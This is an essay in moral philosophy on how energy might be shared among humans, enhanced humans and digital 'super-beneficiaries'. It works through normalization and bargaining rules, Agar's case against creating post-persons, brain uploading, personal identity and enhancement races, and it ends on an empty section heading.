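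Both methods cancel any change that only makes preferences stronger. Suppose Tomas values three possible allocations at 0, 5 and 10, and an alteration raises these values to 0, 45 and 90. Range normalization gives him scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 both before and after, so the alteration doesn't affect the settlement. MacAskill and colleagues mention that one reason to use such a method would be to stop a utility monster with extremely strong preferences from having too much influence.

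Tomas could still gain by changing the shape of his preferences. Suppose he and Ruth have ten units of energy to share and each values every unit equally. Every division then gives the same total score, so they take five units each. Tomas now alters himself to care only about getting at least nine units. Under range normalization, giving him nine scores 1 for him and 0.1 for Ruth, and no other division totals more than 1, so he gets nine. Variance normalization does not prevent this kind of gain. If it treats all eleven divisions into whole units as equally likely, a threshold of nine gets Tomas nothing, but a threshold of ten gets him all ten units. Only one division in eleven would then satisfy him, so the method gives more weight to satisfying him. His gain counts for about 3.5 on the common scale, against about 3.2 for Ruth's loss of everything.

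MacAskill and colleagues criticize range normalization on similar grounds. It uses only the values of the best and worst options, so it gives too much influence to a theory that sorts nearly all options into two categories, such as forbidden and permitted.

A person could also pretend to have such preferences. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that any method of this type is vulnerable to lying unless it lets one party dictate the result or sometimes passes over an option that would be better for everyone. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that when people use variance normalization to weigh moral theories, it can also recommend a series of choices that all of those theories rank below the opposite choices. If the same is true for people, the settlement could lead to a series of reasonable-looking decisions that leave everyone worse off.

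Shulman and Bostrom raise three objections to equal-say methods, including that these methods might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. They also object that the methods leave out the emotions and other signs people normally use to judge how much someone wants something. This seems to me the most serious objection for enhancement, because the same rescaling that blocks Tomas's bid for more pleasure would also give no extra weight to a real ninefold increase in his pain.

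Their remaining objection is that equal-say methods give someone who could do well alone the same weight as someone who could not, so the more powerful party has little reason to accept the result and may prefer to walk away.

### Bargaining

A contractarian approach addresses that last objection by giving each party the weight it could win in real or hypothetical negotiations. One standard model, named after the mathematician John Nash, defines each party's gain as what it would get from an agreement minus what it would have if the talks failed. The model then picks the division that maximizes the product of these gains.

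Suppose Tomas and the digital mind are negotiating over 100 units of energy, neither has diminishing returns, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If Tomas gets x units, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), which is largest when each gets 50. If the mind gains nine times as much from each unit, the product becomes 9x(100 − x), which is still largest at 50. The mind's greater capacity doesn't change the result because it multiplies the product by nine for every possible division.

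A better fallback does increase Tomas's share. If he could secure 40 units without an agreement, the product would be (x − 40)(100 − x), and he would get 70. So he has no reason to intensify his pleasures to get a larger share, but he has good reason to acquire abilities that would let him manage without the mind or leave the mind worse off without him. Thinking faster or learning to produce his own energy could help him do this.

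Bargaining also removes his reward for making himself dependent on energy. The rule that maximizes total welfare gave him all nine of the units available to him and Ruth, because each one raised his welfare by two. Under Nash's model, his starting welfare of −10 is also his fallback, so only his gains above −10 count. He and Ruth therefore get 4.5 units each, which leaves his welfare at −1, lower than if he had not altered himself.

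Shulman and Bostrom accept that a contractarian approach would limit super-beneficiaries to what their bargaining power could win. It might favour humans at first, because they could claim a large share while they were still much more powerful than digital minds. But that advantage might not last, and Shulman and Bostrom note that a contractarian might also give extra weight to AI systems that have only the potential to become powerful.

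The main objection to the bargaining approach is that it comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Ruth gets 4.5 units only because Tomas needs her agreement. If he and the digital mind could run the settlement without her, they could agree to split the energy between themselves and leave her with whatever she could find alone. Shulman and Bostrom add that bargaining offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. If Tomas wanted to give Ruth some of his energy because she was cold, he could not use the theory to decide how much.

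## The view that humans should neither create nor become such beings

The rules considered so far all set how much super-beneficiaries should get once they are part of the settlement. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks humans should avoid the problem by neither creating nor becoming beings whose claims would override their own. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he objects only to radical enhancement, which raises human capacities far beyond anything people can reach now. In an earlier book, he defended parents who want to enhance their children.

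### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Shulman and Bostrom cite the book for the argument that humans have a reason to oppose creating "posthumans", the products of radical enhancement. Posthumans would have some combination of higher moral status, greater power and more potential for well-being, so their claims would take precedence over those of ordinary people. Humans may have this reason because of what they stand to lose, even if an impartial observer would welcome the posthumans.

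Part of Agar's case, quoted by the philosopher John Danaher in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), is that members of one species can rightly value ways of living that have no value for members of another. A posthuman life might therefore be worse by human standards even if posthumans enjoyed it. This may not count against Tomas, though. According to Jamie Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar defines a species by its members' ability and desire to reproduce with one another, and a man whose pleasures are nine times as intense could still have children with another human.

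The argument about competing claims does apply to him. Danaher's summary in *Citizen Cyborg* (2011) describes what might happen if posthumans adopted either of two familiar moral theories. One is contract theory, in which people accept moral rules because everyone gains from cooperating. Rawls derived equal rights from such a contract by having the parties choose rules without knowing their own talents, but posthumans might refuse to ignore their enhancements. People cooperate with guide dogs, and give them food and shelter in return, without treating them as equals.

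Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, might not protect humans either. Peter Singer condemns the ill-treatment of animals because it harms them more than it benefits people, but he accepts that some animal experiments might be justified. Posthumans could reason the same way about experiments on humans. Bronstein mentions Agar's example of people with greatly extended lives, who would have so many more years at stake that they would have good reason to test treatments on people with ordinary lifespans.

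The sociologist James Hughes hopes to prevent such outcomes by giving the same rights to all persons, including great apes, posthumans and AI systems. Agar doubts that posthumans would follow this ideal. As the first part of *Citizen Cyborg* points out, slavery continued well after thinkers had rejected it. Agar therefore puts the burden on supporters of radical enhancement to show that humans can avoid the bad outcomes.

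### Whether anyone can rank above a person

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong* (2012), Agar argued that super-patients, which he calls post-persons, are possible and that creating them would be wrong.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubted that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible. On his account, a person is a being that can act on reasons and answer to others for what it does. Any being with this capacity has the full status of a person, and having more of the capacity doesn't raise that status. Engineers could raise a sheep's status by giving it human powers of reasoning, but a person made to reason twice as well would be cleverer and have the same status as before. This explains why people have equal status even though some reason much better than others. Buchanan also thinks that persons are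 already inviolable, so it is hard to see what further protection a higher status could bring. He adds that nobody has described what would qualify a being for a higher status.

Agar replies that equality among people shows only that moderate differences don't matter. A language school may put everyone who knows some Spanish in one intermediate class, though their ability varies, and still have an advanced class. Personhood could be like the intermediate class and include the whole human range. On inviolability, he borrows a point from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. If a reactor is about to destroy a town, it may be right to sacrifice a few of the plant's workers to stop it. Persons are therefore not absolutely inviolable, and some other being could be more inviolable than they are.

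Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to describe a higher status. In *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013), he wrote that if mice understood why reasoning gives people a higher status than theirs, they would be able to reason and would be persons themselves. He would therefore defer to beings who reason better than humans, as weaker mathematics students defer to stronger ones. He predicts that such beings would recognize a status above personhood. He thinks the levels of status are unlikely to stop with us, because we already know of three, occupied by rocks, sentient animals and persons, and practical reasoning could improve without limit.

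This evidence is weak. Rocks have no moral importance, so only two of the three levels contain beings that matter for their own sake. Humans would also observe the same three levels if theirs were the highest possible.

Even if Buchanan's threshold is the only one, it may not protect humans. In *The perils of post-persons*, Sparrow (2012) argues that what counts as practical reasoning depends on what a community regards as normal. Adults deny children full standing although children can reason to some extent. Beings who lived for 100,000 years might similarly decide that humans cannot sustain a thought long enough to reason properly.

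### What unenhanced people would lose

Agar assumes that super-patients would treat everyone exactly as they deserve. He still expects ordinary people to lose, because sacrificing them would be justified for more purposes. At present, it may be right to sacrifice a person to prevent a catastrophe, but not to obtain a benefit such as a medical advance. Agar considers whether people have this protection because they can reason, in which case they would keep it when super-patients arrived, or because they have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case they would lose it. He favours the second explanation because people already accept lethal experiments on monkeys to benefit humans.

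Agar doubts that super-patients would make up for these losses. People would not put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for a Parkinson's treatment, even if experiments on monkeys had made the treatment possible. He therefore describes super-patients as "especially morally needy beings". He argues that nobody has a duty to create them, and that people can avoid having to meet their needs by not creating them.

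Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, thinks the monkeys are a poor comparison. People often treat animals worse than morality allows, whereas Agar assumes that super-patients never mistreat anybody. If morality requires super-patients to compensate those they harm, unenhanced people might end up no worse off. Sparrow rejects Agar's assumption. He thinks the most important question is how super-patients would actually behave, and people's abuse of animals makes him pessimistic.

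Douglas thinks it might still be right to create super-patients even if the unenhanced lost overall. He imagines a world with all of today's sentient animals except people, and an observer who can add people to it. The animals would be worse off, but many of the people would have rich lives, and it is not clear that adding them would be wrong.

Ingmar Persson makes a similar objection in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013). An outcome that is bad for the unenhanced is not bad overall if the benefits to super-patients outweigh the harm, and Persson thinks Agar assumes without argument that they don't. In an earlier reply to Agar's book, *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, Persson argued that only the prospect of impermissible harm gives humans a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing. If enhancement also made people morally better,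 they would be unlikely to cause such harm.

That earlier argument seems too strong. The workers in McMahan's example would have had good reason to oppose an unsafe reactor, even if sacrificing them later was the right thing to do. Agar makes a similar point about climate change. If a society's farmland fails and it shares out the scarce food fairly, the people who go hungry can still complain about the earlier choices that caused the shortage, though not about how the food was divided.

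The charge of bias is harder to answer. Agar replied in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* (2013) that benefits to radically enhanced people cannot morally compensate for harming the unenhanced, who would be the worst off. That reply depends on giving the worse off very strong priority. He could also return to the human-relative reasons in his book, which openly favour humans, but those would not show that creating super-patients is bad from an impartial point of view.

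His claim that nobody has a duty to create such beings also depends on disputed views about future people. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers think we must ensure the future contains more happiness than suffering. That might require creating happy super-beneficiaries to offset other beings' misery. A person-affecting view rules out a duty to create them for their own sake, but it may not protect later generations of humans. Today's choices will affect which people are born, so those people could not say that a decision to create super-beneficiaries had made them worse off.

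### A stronger claim without a higher status

Tomas's alteration makes his pleasures stronger without improving his reasoning. On Buchanan's account, he is still a person like Ruth, and even Agar's comparison with language classes gives no reason to assign him a higher moral status. But he gains more than she does from each unit of energy, and Buchanan's threshold doesn't limit claims based on welfare capacity.

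Suppose status multiplies the weight of a being's interests, as Kagan's view suggests. If welfare follows the logarithmic formula, shares are proportional to s × a, where s is status and a is capacity. A being with a status of 3 and a capacity of 3 then has nine times Ruth's weight, so it gets 90 of 100 units and she gets 10. If Buchanan is right, both have a status of 1 and the split is 75 to 25, which more than doubles Ruth's share but still leaves her with a third of the other being's. With constant returns, she would get nothing on either view.

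Her inviolability may stop anyone from killing her for her energy or using her in an experiment, but the settlement could still leave her in a cold house without violating her in Buchanan's sense.

Some accounts of moral status, however, tie it to welfare capacity. Sparrow observes that if status depends on a being's interests, beings with more or stronger interests could have a higher status. His examples include beings that live for hundreds of centuries or feel pleasures humans cannot imagine, and either trait could also make a being a super-beneficiary. But anyone who takes this view has to avoid counting the same advantage twice, once as a stronger interest and again as a reason to give that interest extra weight.

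Agar's 2012 paper is about moral status, but its reasoning also applies to capacity for welfare. A super-beneficiary's needs would also take precedence under welfare-based allocation, and people could avoid having to meet those needs by not creating the being. So even if Buchanan is right that nothing has a higher moral status than a person, humans would still have a reason to fear super-beneficiaries.

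### When digital super-beneficiaries already exist

Agar's advice works best before any super-beneficiary exists. If Ruth and Tomas live alone and share their energy equally, they can keep their equal shares by not building the digital mind and not altering themselves. Once the mind is running, both humans have weak claims, and Tomas can no longer prevent the conflict by leaving himself unaltered.

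The case against creating super-beneficiaries then becomes stronger than the case against becoming one. As long as humans still receive something, each additional digital mind could reduce their share, so they have a reason not to build more. But if Tomas enhances himself, he takes far less from Ruth than he would have if the two of them had been alone.

An appeal to precaution does not settle the matter. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) examines a strong version of the precautionary principle, which forbids any policy with a serious risk regardless of its benefits. If people apply the principle only to enhancement, they ignore the risks of not enhancing, which may be worse. If they apply it to every option, it may forbid them all. Douglas was thinking of problems such as climate change that enhanced people might help to solve, but his objection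 also applies to the settlement, where enhancing Tomas puts Ruth at risk and leaving both humans unenhanced puts them both at risk.

The same change affects Agar's argument about status. If people are safe only while nobody has a higher status than theirs, every human loses that protection once the first digital super-patient exists. A human who then became a super-patient would add to the number of beings who could benefit from sacrificing others, but would also regain protection. Douglas made the point about regaining protection in 2012, assuming that people keep their identity when they become super-patients.

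Humans also have fewer acceptable ways to protect themselves once digital minds exist. Bronstein reports that Agar distinguishes racism and sexism, which harm actual people, from "mere existential prejudice" against beings whose existence is only theoretical. Refusing to build a digital mind would be existential prejudice at worst, but denying energy to one already running could harm an actual being. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be like advocating racial supremacy, though they note that states now give more help to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. If humans may not put their own kind first, enhancement becomes more attractive, because it strengthens their claims without denying that digital minds' well-being matters.

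### Conflict within humanity

A defender of Agar's position could reply that enhancing Tomas only moves the conflict inside humanity. Ruth would then have two neighbours who could outbid her instead of one, and she would lose an ally, because Tomas would now benefit from the rule that had worked against them both.

Bronstein observes that people too poor to avoid easily treated diseases such as malaria would have no access to radical enhancement. Douglas (2015) adds that the enhanced might become so different that they could no longer sympathize with everyone else. If they could also cooperate in more sophisticated ways, they might have the right to set up political institutions that Ruth could not take part in, much as adults now exclude children from voting. Douglas does not think such harms obviously decide the matter, because enhancement could also help the unenhanced by lowering prices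 and speeding up scientific progress.

These are good reasons not to rely on enhancement to protect humans in general, but they are weaker reasons for Tomas not to enhance himself once the digital mind exists. In the earlier example, where the capacities are 1 and 9, Tomas gains ten times as much energy by enhancing himself as Ruth loses. He could give back all the energy she lost and still have far more than before. But welfare-based allocation gives him no reason to do so, since the energy produces more well-being if he keeps it. Ruth would have to depend on his generosity or on a rule that protected her share.

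*Citizen Cyborg* ends with two ways to avoid a society divided between enhanced and unenhanced people. Society must either require everyone to undergo radical enhancement or restrict it. Agar prefers restrictions because he values human ways of living. Where digital super-beneficiaries already exist, restrictions would keep humans equal to one another but leave them all with weak claims. Enhancing everyone would give each person a claim as strong as the mind's, but would force enhancement on Ruth.

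## Whether a human could match a digital super-beneficiary

Enhancing everyone would protect human shares only if it could make people about as efficient as the digital minds they compete with. Shulman and Bostrom say little about whether it could. They note in a footnote that some of what they hope for digital minds, such as great happiness and superhuman understanding, might be partly available to enhanced people or to uploads, which are human minds run as software after their brains have been copied in enough detail.

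The works they cite offer only limited support. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that it could be very good for people to have health, intellect or emotions far beyond the present human maximum, but he sets aside whether this is feasible and what it would cost. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from another article they cite, Chalmers (2014) argues that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.

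### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

Shulman and Bostrom do not sort their nine paths by who could follow them, but their descriptions suggest the following answers.

| Path | Biological human | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing quickly | No | Yes |
| Living cheaply | A little | Yes |
| Thinking faster | No | Yes |
| Spending more of life in pleasure | Partly | Yes |
| Feeling more intense pleasure | Doubtful | Perhaps |
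| Having preferences that are cheap to satisfy | Partly | Yes |
| Having stronger preferences | Unclear | Unclear |
| Achieving more knowledge, friendship and virtue | Partly | Mostly |
| Having a more efficient size of mind | No | Partly |

An upload could copy itself as fast as it could get hardware, but copying adds claimants without making any of them more efficient. It could also save on food, housing and transport, though Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom cite no evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to keep alive than humans. Even if some are, an upload might cost more to run than a mind designed to be cheap.

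People can already learn to want less, and brain alteration might take this further. But to match a mind that wants only for a red button to be pressed, Tomas would have to lose all his other wishes, and he would then have no use for more energy. Stronger preferences are harder to assess, and Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little argument that digital minds could have them.

Some theories of well-being treat goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement as valuable in themselves. A longer life and a better memory would help Tomas gain more of all of these. But like every adult human, he has already done something wrong, so he could never match the moral record of the digital mind Shulman and Bostrom imagine, which begins life with extensive moral knowledge and never does wrong. Mathers adds that a good life may need a balance of goods, in which case a mind built to excel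 at one of them might be no better off than a human.

The best size for a mind depends on whether welfare grows faster or more slowly than the resources needed to run minds as they get bigger. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare, and an upload could try to expand. If it grows more slowly, the most efficient minds might be as small as an insect's, and Tomas could not shrink that far and keep his memories. He might save some resources by deleting the areas that process detailed vision, though he would lose his sight. Shulman and Bostrom observe that these areas make up much of the human cortex, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else.

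### Thinking faster

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times as fast as people do, given enough hardware. Medicine might add centuries to Tomas's biological life, but he would still experience only one year per calendar year, while a fast digital mind could experience thousands.

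They cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice as much hardware, up to speeds well above the human one. At that rate, a faster mind gets no more welfare from each unit of energy, but it can use more energy without diminishing returns. Tomas's efficiency as an upload therefore depends on how good each day of experience is and how much energy it takes. Suppose his copied brain needs ten units of energy for a day of experience, and a purpose-built mind needs nine for an equally good day. Tomas then gets 90% as much welfare per unit as the other mind, at any speed where energy use rises in proportion to speed.

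Such a gap seems likely because an upload has to reproduce the workings of a brain that evolved to spread genes, while the designers of a new mind can leave out anything that uses resources without adding to welfare.

An existing mind can benefit from running faster, but a human could do so only after uploading. Running Tomas faster as software need not change his memories or character, but he would first have to survive being uploaded, and the resulting upload would have to be conscious.

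Chalmers defends the second of these conditions by imagining that surgeons gradually replace a brain with silicon circuits, each doing exactly what the old part did, so the patient behaves as before. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to vanish when a single tiny part was replaced, or fade while the patient sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both unlikely and concludes that consciousness would probably remain. Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, uploading would be useless to Tomas, but a conscious digital competitor running on ordinary computer hardware would also be impossible.

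### How close researchers are to uploading a person

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on Tomas's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory he never wrote down, it would probably make one up.

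By one estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have mapped all the connections in several adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Models based on such maps reproduce some worm behaviours and some known activity in fly circuits. But nobody has yet recorded every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Some simulations approach the human brain in size but use greatly simplified neurons.

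Mammal brains are much harder to map. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the traced connections would add $7–21 billion. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons.

A complete map of a brain would still not be enough to run it. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, explain that connections between neurons can look alike but behave differently, depending partly on which molecules they contain. They propose training a machine-learning system to predict behaviour from structure. The training would require many tissue samples that researchers had both imaged in molecular detail and tested with drugs, light or other interventions, and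 no large enough collection exists. They suggest trying the method on the retina first, because scientists already understand its cells well.

According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away. AI has already cut the cost of tracing neurons, and further progress could make emulation possible sooner. But Kording and colleagues think the main obstacle is a shortage of laboratory data rather than of ideas, so better software alone may not remove it.

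The current method also destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one. Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest way to upload a person, but the technology being developed points towards the riskier option of scanning a dead brain and running a copy.

### Feeling more pleasure

Tomas could change his capacity for pleasure without leaving his biological brain, at least up to a point. Shulman and Bostrom note that hunger limits the pleasure people take in food, and that boredom and tolerance dull most pleasures that last. Pleasure in high status is scarce because not everybody can outrank everybody else. Shulman and Bostrom expect that technology arriving shortly before or after advanced machine intelligence could greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain in human lives.

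But besides citing the expense of surgery or drug treatment, they warn that radical changes to a person's psychology might destroy that person's identity or other features of human nature that people value. Designers of a new mind avoid both problems because they aren't altering an existing person.

Bostrom thinks that most people could become far happier while staying within the present human range, since some people already enjoy levels of well-being that others never reach. He suspects that above that range there may be a limit to how happy a human brain can stay without mania or some other imbalance that would keep the person from engaging with the world. A differently built mind might feel much greater bliss and still function normally.

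Even so, Mathers worries that a digital mind that never tired of a pleasure could get stuck repeating it. Such a life might still be excellent if pleasure is all that matters, but it would be poor if well-being requires a variety of goods. Tomas would face the same problem if he had his capacity for boredom removed.

Mathers also suspects that the greatest possible pleasure is equally intense for every being that can feel pleasure. Tomas would then have less catching up to do, because his best moments would already be as intense as the digital mind's, only rarer and shorter. A commenter replied that someone could copy a human brain digitally and then change the copy in steps, each designed to intensify its experiences. Mathers conceded that his simple method for comparing minds probably fails, because people may differ in how bad their worst pain is relative to their best pleasure. If the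 commenter is right, an uploaded human mind could gradually gain a wider range of pleasure.

### Falling slightly short

These changes could make Tomas much better off without making him a match for the digital mind. How much the remaining gap affects his share of the settlement's energy depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the mind gets 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of energy and Tomas starts at 1. The table shows his share as he improves, first with constant returns and then with welfare equal to the square root of what constant returns would give.

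| Tomas's efficiency (the mind has 1,000) | Share with constant returns | Share with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0% | 9% |
| 500 | 0% | 33% |
| 900 | 0% | 47% |
| 1,000 | Undetermined | 50% |

With square-root returns, Tomas has little reason to match the mind fully, because reaching 900 raises his share by about 47 percentage points and closing the remaining gap adds fewer than three. With constant returns, reaching 900 doesn't increase his share, because every unit of energy still does more good in the mind. Returns could also diminish so quickly that greater efficiency would reduce his share, as in the earlier examples.

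Uploading would move Tomas towards the column where being almost as efficient as a rival earns no share, because the returns from running faster stay close to constant until the hardware nears its limits. Over that range, an upload that needed ten units for a day of experience would lose everything to a purpose-built rival that needed nine.

The rival may not stay at 1,000 either. Shulman and Bostrom expect that software owners could delete an older digital mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. Tomas can't keep up that way because he wants to survive the upgrade. If the new edition reached 10,000 and he stayed at 900, his share with square-root returns would drop from 47% to about 8%. Older digital minds would fall behind too, and Shulman and Bostrom mention that obsolete ones might not earn enough to survive.

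### Whether Tomas would be the one who benefits

Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, argues that an enhancement does not benefit you if it removes something essential to who you are, because someone else will then enjoy the sharper mind and fitter body. If being the same person depends on memory and psychology, it seems clear to her that routine repair of ageing cells is safe and that erasing all memories of childhood is not. But she thinks most changes on the way to a superhuman mind may fall somewhere in between.

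Tomas could probably reach an efficiency of 100 by adding to what he already has, but to get from 900 to 1,000, he might have to give up his boredom, his sight, or attachments that take a lot of energy to satisfy. As he gets closer to the design of the most efficient digital mind, the case that he is still the one who benefits gets weaker.

Bostrom discusses a similar worry using an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who is turned into the composer Joseph Haydn. Even if Haydn's life was better, Bloggs might gain nothing, because he would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and personality. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman need not be like this. He considers the case for survival strongest when:

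- the change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones
- it happens gradually
- the person freely and competently chooses each step
- the person can still use their old capacities from time to time
- they keep their memories and many of their basic desires
- they keep many of their relationships
- the change makes sense as part of their life story

Not every condition has to be fully met, but the list helps identify which paths are risky. A much longer life could satisfy all of them. Running his mind faster would preserve Tomas's memories and desires but strain his relationships. At a thousand times human speed, he would wait almost 17 hours of his own time for Ruth to finish a one-minute reply. Replacing his desires with ones that are easier to satisfy would directly violate the condition about basic desires.

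Bostrom also compares enhancement to growing up. Adults have far greater capacities than infants and remember almost nothing of infancy, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. A standard of identity strict enough to rule out enhancement might rule out growing up too. This is a good reason to allow very large improvements, but it is less helpful for matching a digital super-beneficiary, because the most efficient possible mind could differ from Tomas much more than he differs from the child he once was.

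Philosophers disagree about what survival requires. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% favoured psychological views of personal identity, 17% favoured biological views, and 12% thought that identity is a further fact beyond both. Respondents also considered a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Among supporters of psychological views, 67% thought the person would survive and 22% thought the person would die, compared with 12% and 70% among supporters of biological views.

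On a psychological view, Tomas can survive uploading if enough of his memories, intentions and character carry over in the right way. Chalmers is unsure whether a person would survive having their brain scanned and destroyed. If the scan left the original alive, most people would say that the original was Tomas and the upload was a copy, and it is hard to see why killing the original would turn the copy into him. But Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person could survive having 1% of their brain replaced each month for 100 months. He thinks people could even survive changing to a wholly different mental design one component at a time, if each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the next.

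That is the most promising answer to the dilemma, because it would let Tomas reach any design if he changed slowly enough. Schneider raises an old difficulty for it. The philosopher Thomas Reid imagined a general who remembers his first campaign as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged at school, which he still remembered as an officer. If shared memory makes someone the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Supporters of psychological views can reply that a chain of overlapping connections is enough, so the general does count as the boy. But a long chain could also link Tomas to a digital mind that remembers nothing about him and wants nothing he wanted. He might reasonably wonder why he should give up his present life for its sake.

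Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, applies Parfit's work to this question. Parfit held that if survival consists only of continuity, it comes in degrees, and any line between surviving and not surviving is partly arbitrary. He concluded that identity does not matter. He thought it makes sense to care about continuity, but less than people usually care about survival, and less still as the continuity weakens. Weir argues that supporters of radical enhancement rely on two incompatible views of identity. They promise people a future they will personally enjoy, which matters so much only if identity is a deep fact beyond continuity, but they also say enhancement can deliver this because identity is nothing more than continuity.

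The philosopher Ernest Sosa rejected Parfit's conclusion. He argued that someone who loves cubes and learns that they are just solids with six square faces should start to value such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir replies that someone who treasures amethyst because they believe it prevents drunkenness can sensibly value it less when they learn that it is only violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on whether people care about their future because they believe in something deeper than continuity, a question many have probably never asked themselves.

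Tomas has fewer options if survival requires a living brain or body, because an upload would then be somebody else. He could still live longer, become happier within human limits and learn to want less, but he could not upload himself to think faster. If identity is a further fact, such as having the same soul, there may be no limit in principle to the changes he could survive, but nobody could check whether he had survived them.

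Weir does not think Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement helps here. A person could probably survive having 1% of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100%. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, perform the same functions as the tissue they replace, but Weir thinks this matters only if preserving a brain's functions preserves the person, which is the point in dispute. The argument is even weaker for hedonic enhancement, since the new parts would be meant to work differently from the old ones.

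Weir concludes that people on both sides should prefer conservative enhancements. Those who value continuity should want to keep as much of it as possible, and those who believe in a further fact should avoid large changes because they can't tell which ones are fatal. Weir was not writing about shares of resources, but following his advice would affect Tomas's share very differently in the two columns of the table. With square-root returns, Tomas would still receive 9% of the energy if he stopped at 100. With constant returns, he would receive nothing unless he made the changes that put his survival most in doubt.

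Whether Tomas survives the alteration makes no difference under welfare-based allocation, which sends energy to whoever gains most from it. But it does matter under a rule that discounts capacities people chose to cultivate. If he survives, the rule discounts his new capacity because he chose it. If he does not, the being that replaces him did not choose its capacity, so the rule can count that capacity in full, as it can for his daughter. An alteration drastic enough to end Tomas's life could therefore earn a larger share than one he survived.

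## Whether rewarding capacity would start a race, and what rules could restrain it

If Tomas can get more energy by enhancing himself, his neighbours have reason to do the same, both to gain a larger share and to avoid losing part of what they have. How badly this could turn out depends mostly on how much people must give up to enhance themselves.

### Ten equal neighbours

Suppose ten people share 100 units of energy under welfare-based allocation. Each person's welfare is a ln x, where x is their energy and a is their capacity, and everyone starts with a = 1. Shares are proportional to a, so each person gets 10 units and has a welfare of 2.30.

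Tomas then doubles his capacity. The ten capacities now add up to 11, so he gets two elevenths of the energy, or 18.2 units, and each of the others gets 9.1. His welfare rises by 3.50 to 5.80. The other nine lose about 0.10 each, or 0.86 together, so total welfare rises by 2.64.

The alteration also imposes a burden on Tomas, such as pain, risk or years of training, which we can measure on the same scale as welfare. He will go ahead if the burden is below 3.50, because he doesn't take his neighbours' loss into account. But if it is above 2.64, total welfare falls. With a burden of 3, for example, he gains 0.50 and the settlement as a whole loses 0.36.

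Doubling his capacity would have gained him 2.30 even if his share had stayed at 10 units. The larger share is therefore worth another 1.20 to him, but 0.86 of that is offset by his neighbours' losses. The remaining 0.34 is a net gain from moving energy to someone who gets more out of it.

If nine people have doubled their capacity and Ruth has not, her share drops from 10 units to 5.3 and her welfare from 2.30 to 1.66. Doubling would bring her back to 10 units and raise her welfare to 4.61, a gain of 2.94. The last person to double gains the least, so if the alteration itself lowers a person's welfare by less than 2.94, each of the ten does best to enhance regardless of what the others do. Once they all have, everyone is back to 10 units and has gained 2.30. If the alteration itself lowered each person's welfare by 2.60, they would all have been better off if nobody had enhanced.

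| Cost of doubling | What people do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.30 | All ten enhance | Everyone ends up better off |
| 2.30 to 2.94 | All ten enhance | Everyone ends up worse off |
| 2.94 to 3.50 | Some enhance | Total welfare falls |
| Above 3.50 | Nobody enhances | Nothing changes |

Kaplow's claim that everyone would gain if everyone developed inexpensive tastes therefore holds here only when the alteration costs less than 2.30.

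The race also doesn't have to stop after one round. When everyone has a capacity of 2, the first person to reach 4 gains 7.00, twice as much as Tomas gained from the first doubling. Unless the cost of each doubling rises as fast as the reward, people have more and more reason to continue.

These results depend on the shape of the curve. Under the formula a ln x, a person with one unit of energy has zero welfare. If people instead needed 10 units, their current share, to reach zero, doubling everyone's capacity would leave their welfare at zero, and all the resources put into the race would be wasted. Other kinds of enhancement might not start a race at all. If returns diminish quickly (n = 2) and Tomas doubles his efficiency rather than his intensity, his share falls from 10 units to 7.3 and everyone else's rises to 10.3. His neighbours would welcome his enhancement, and the settlement might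 have to subsidize enhancement instead of restraining it.

With constant returns, the race is far more intense. Suppose ten people share 100 units of energy equally, and each gets one unit of welfare from each unit of energy. If Tomas raises his capacity by 1%, he gets all 100 units of energy. He gains 91 units of welfare and the others lose 90 between them, so he has a very strong incentive to make a change that raises total welfare by only 1 unit.

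### Tullock's contest

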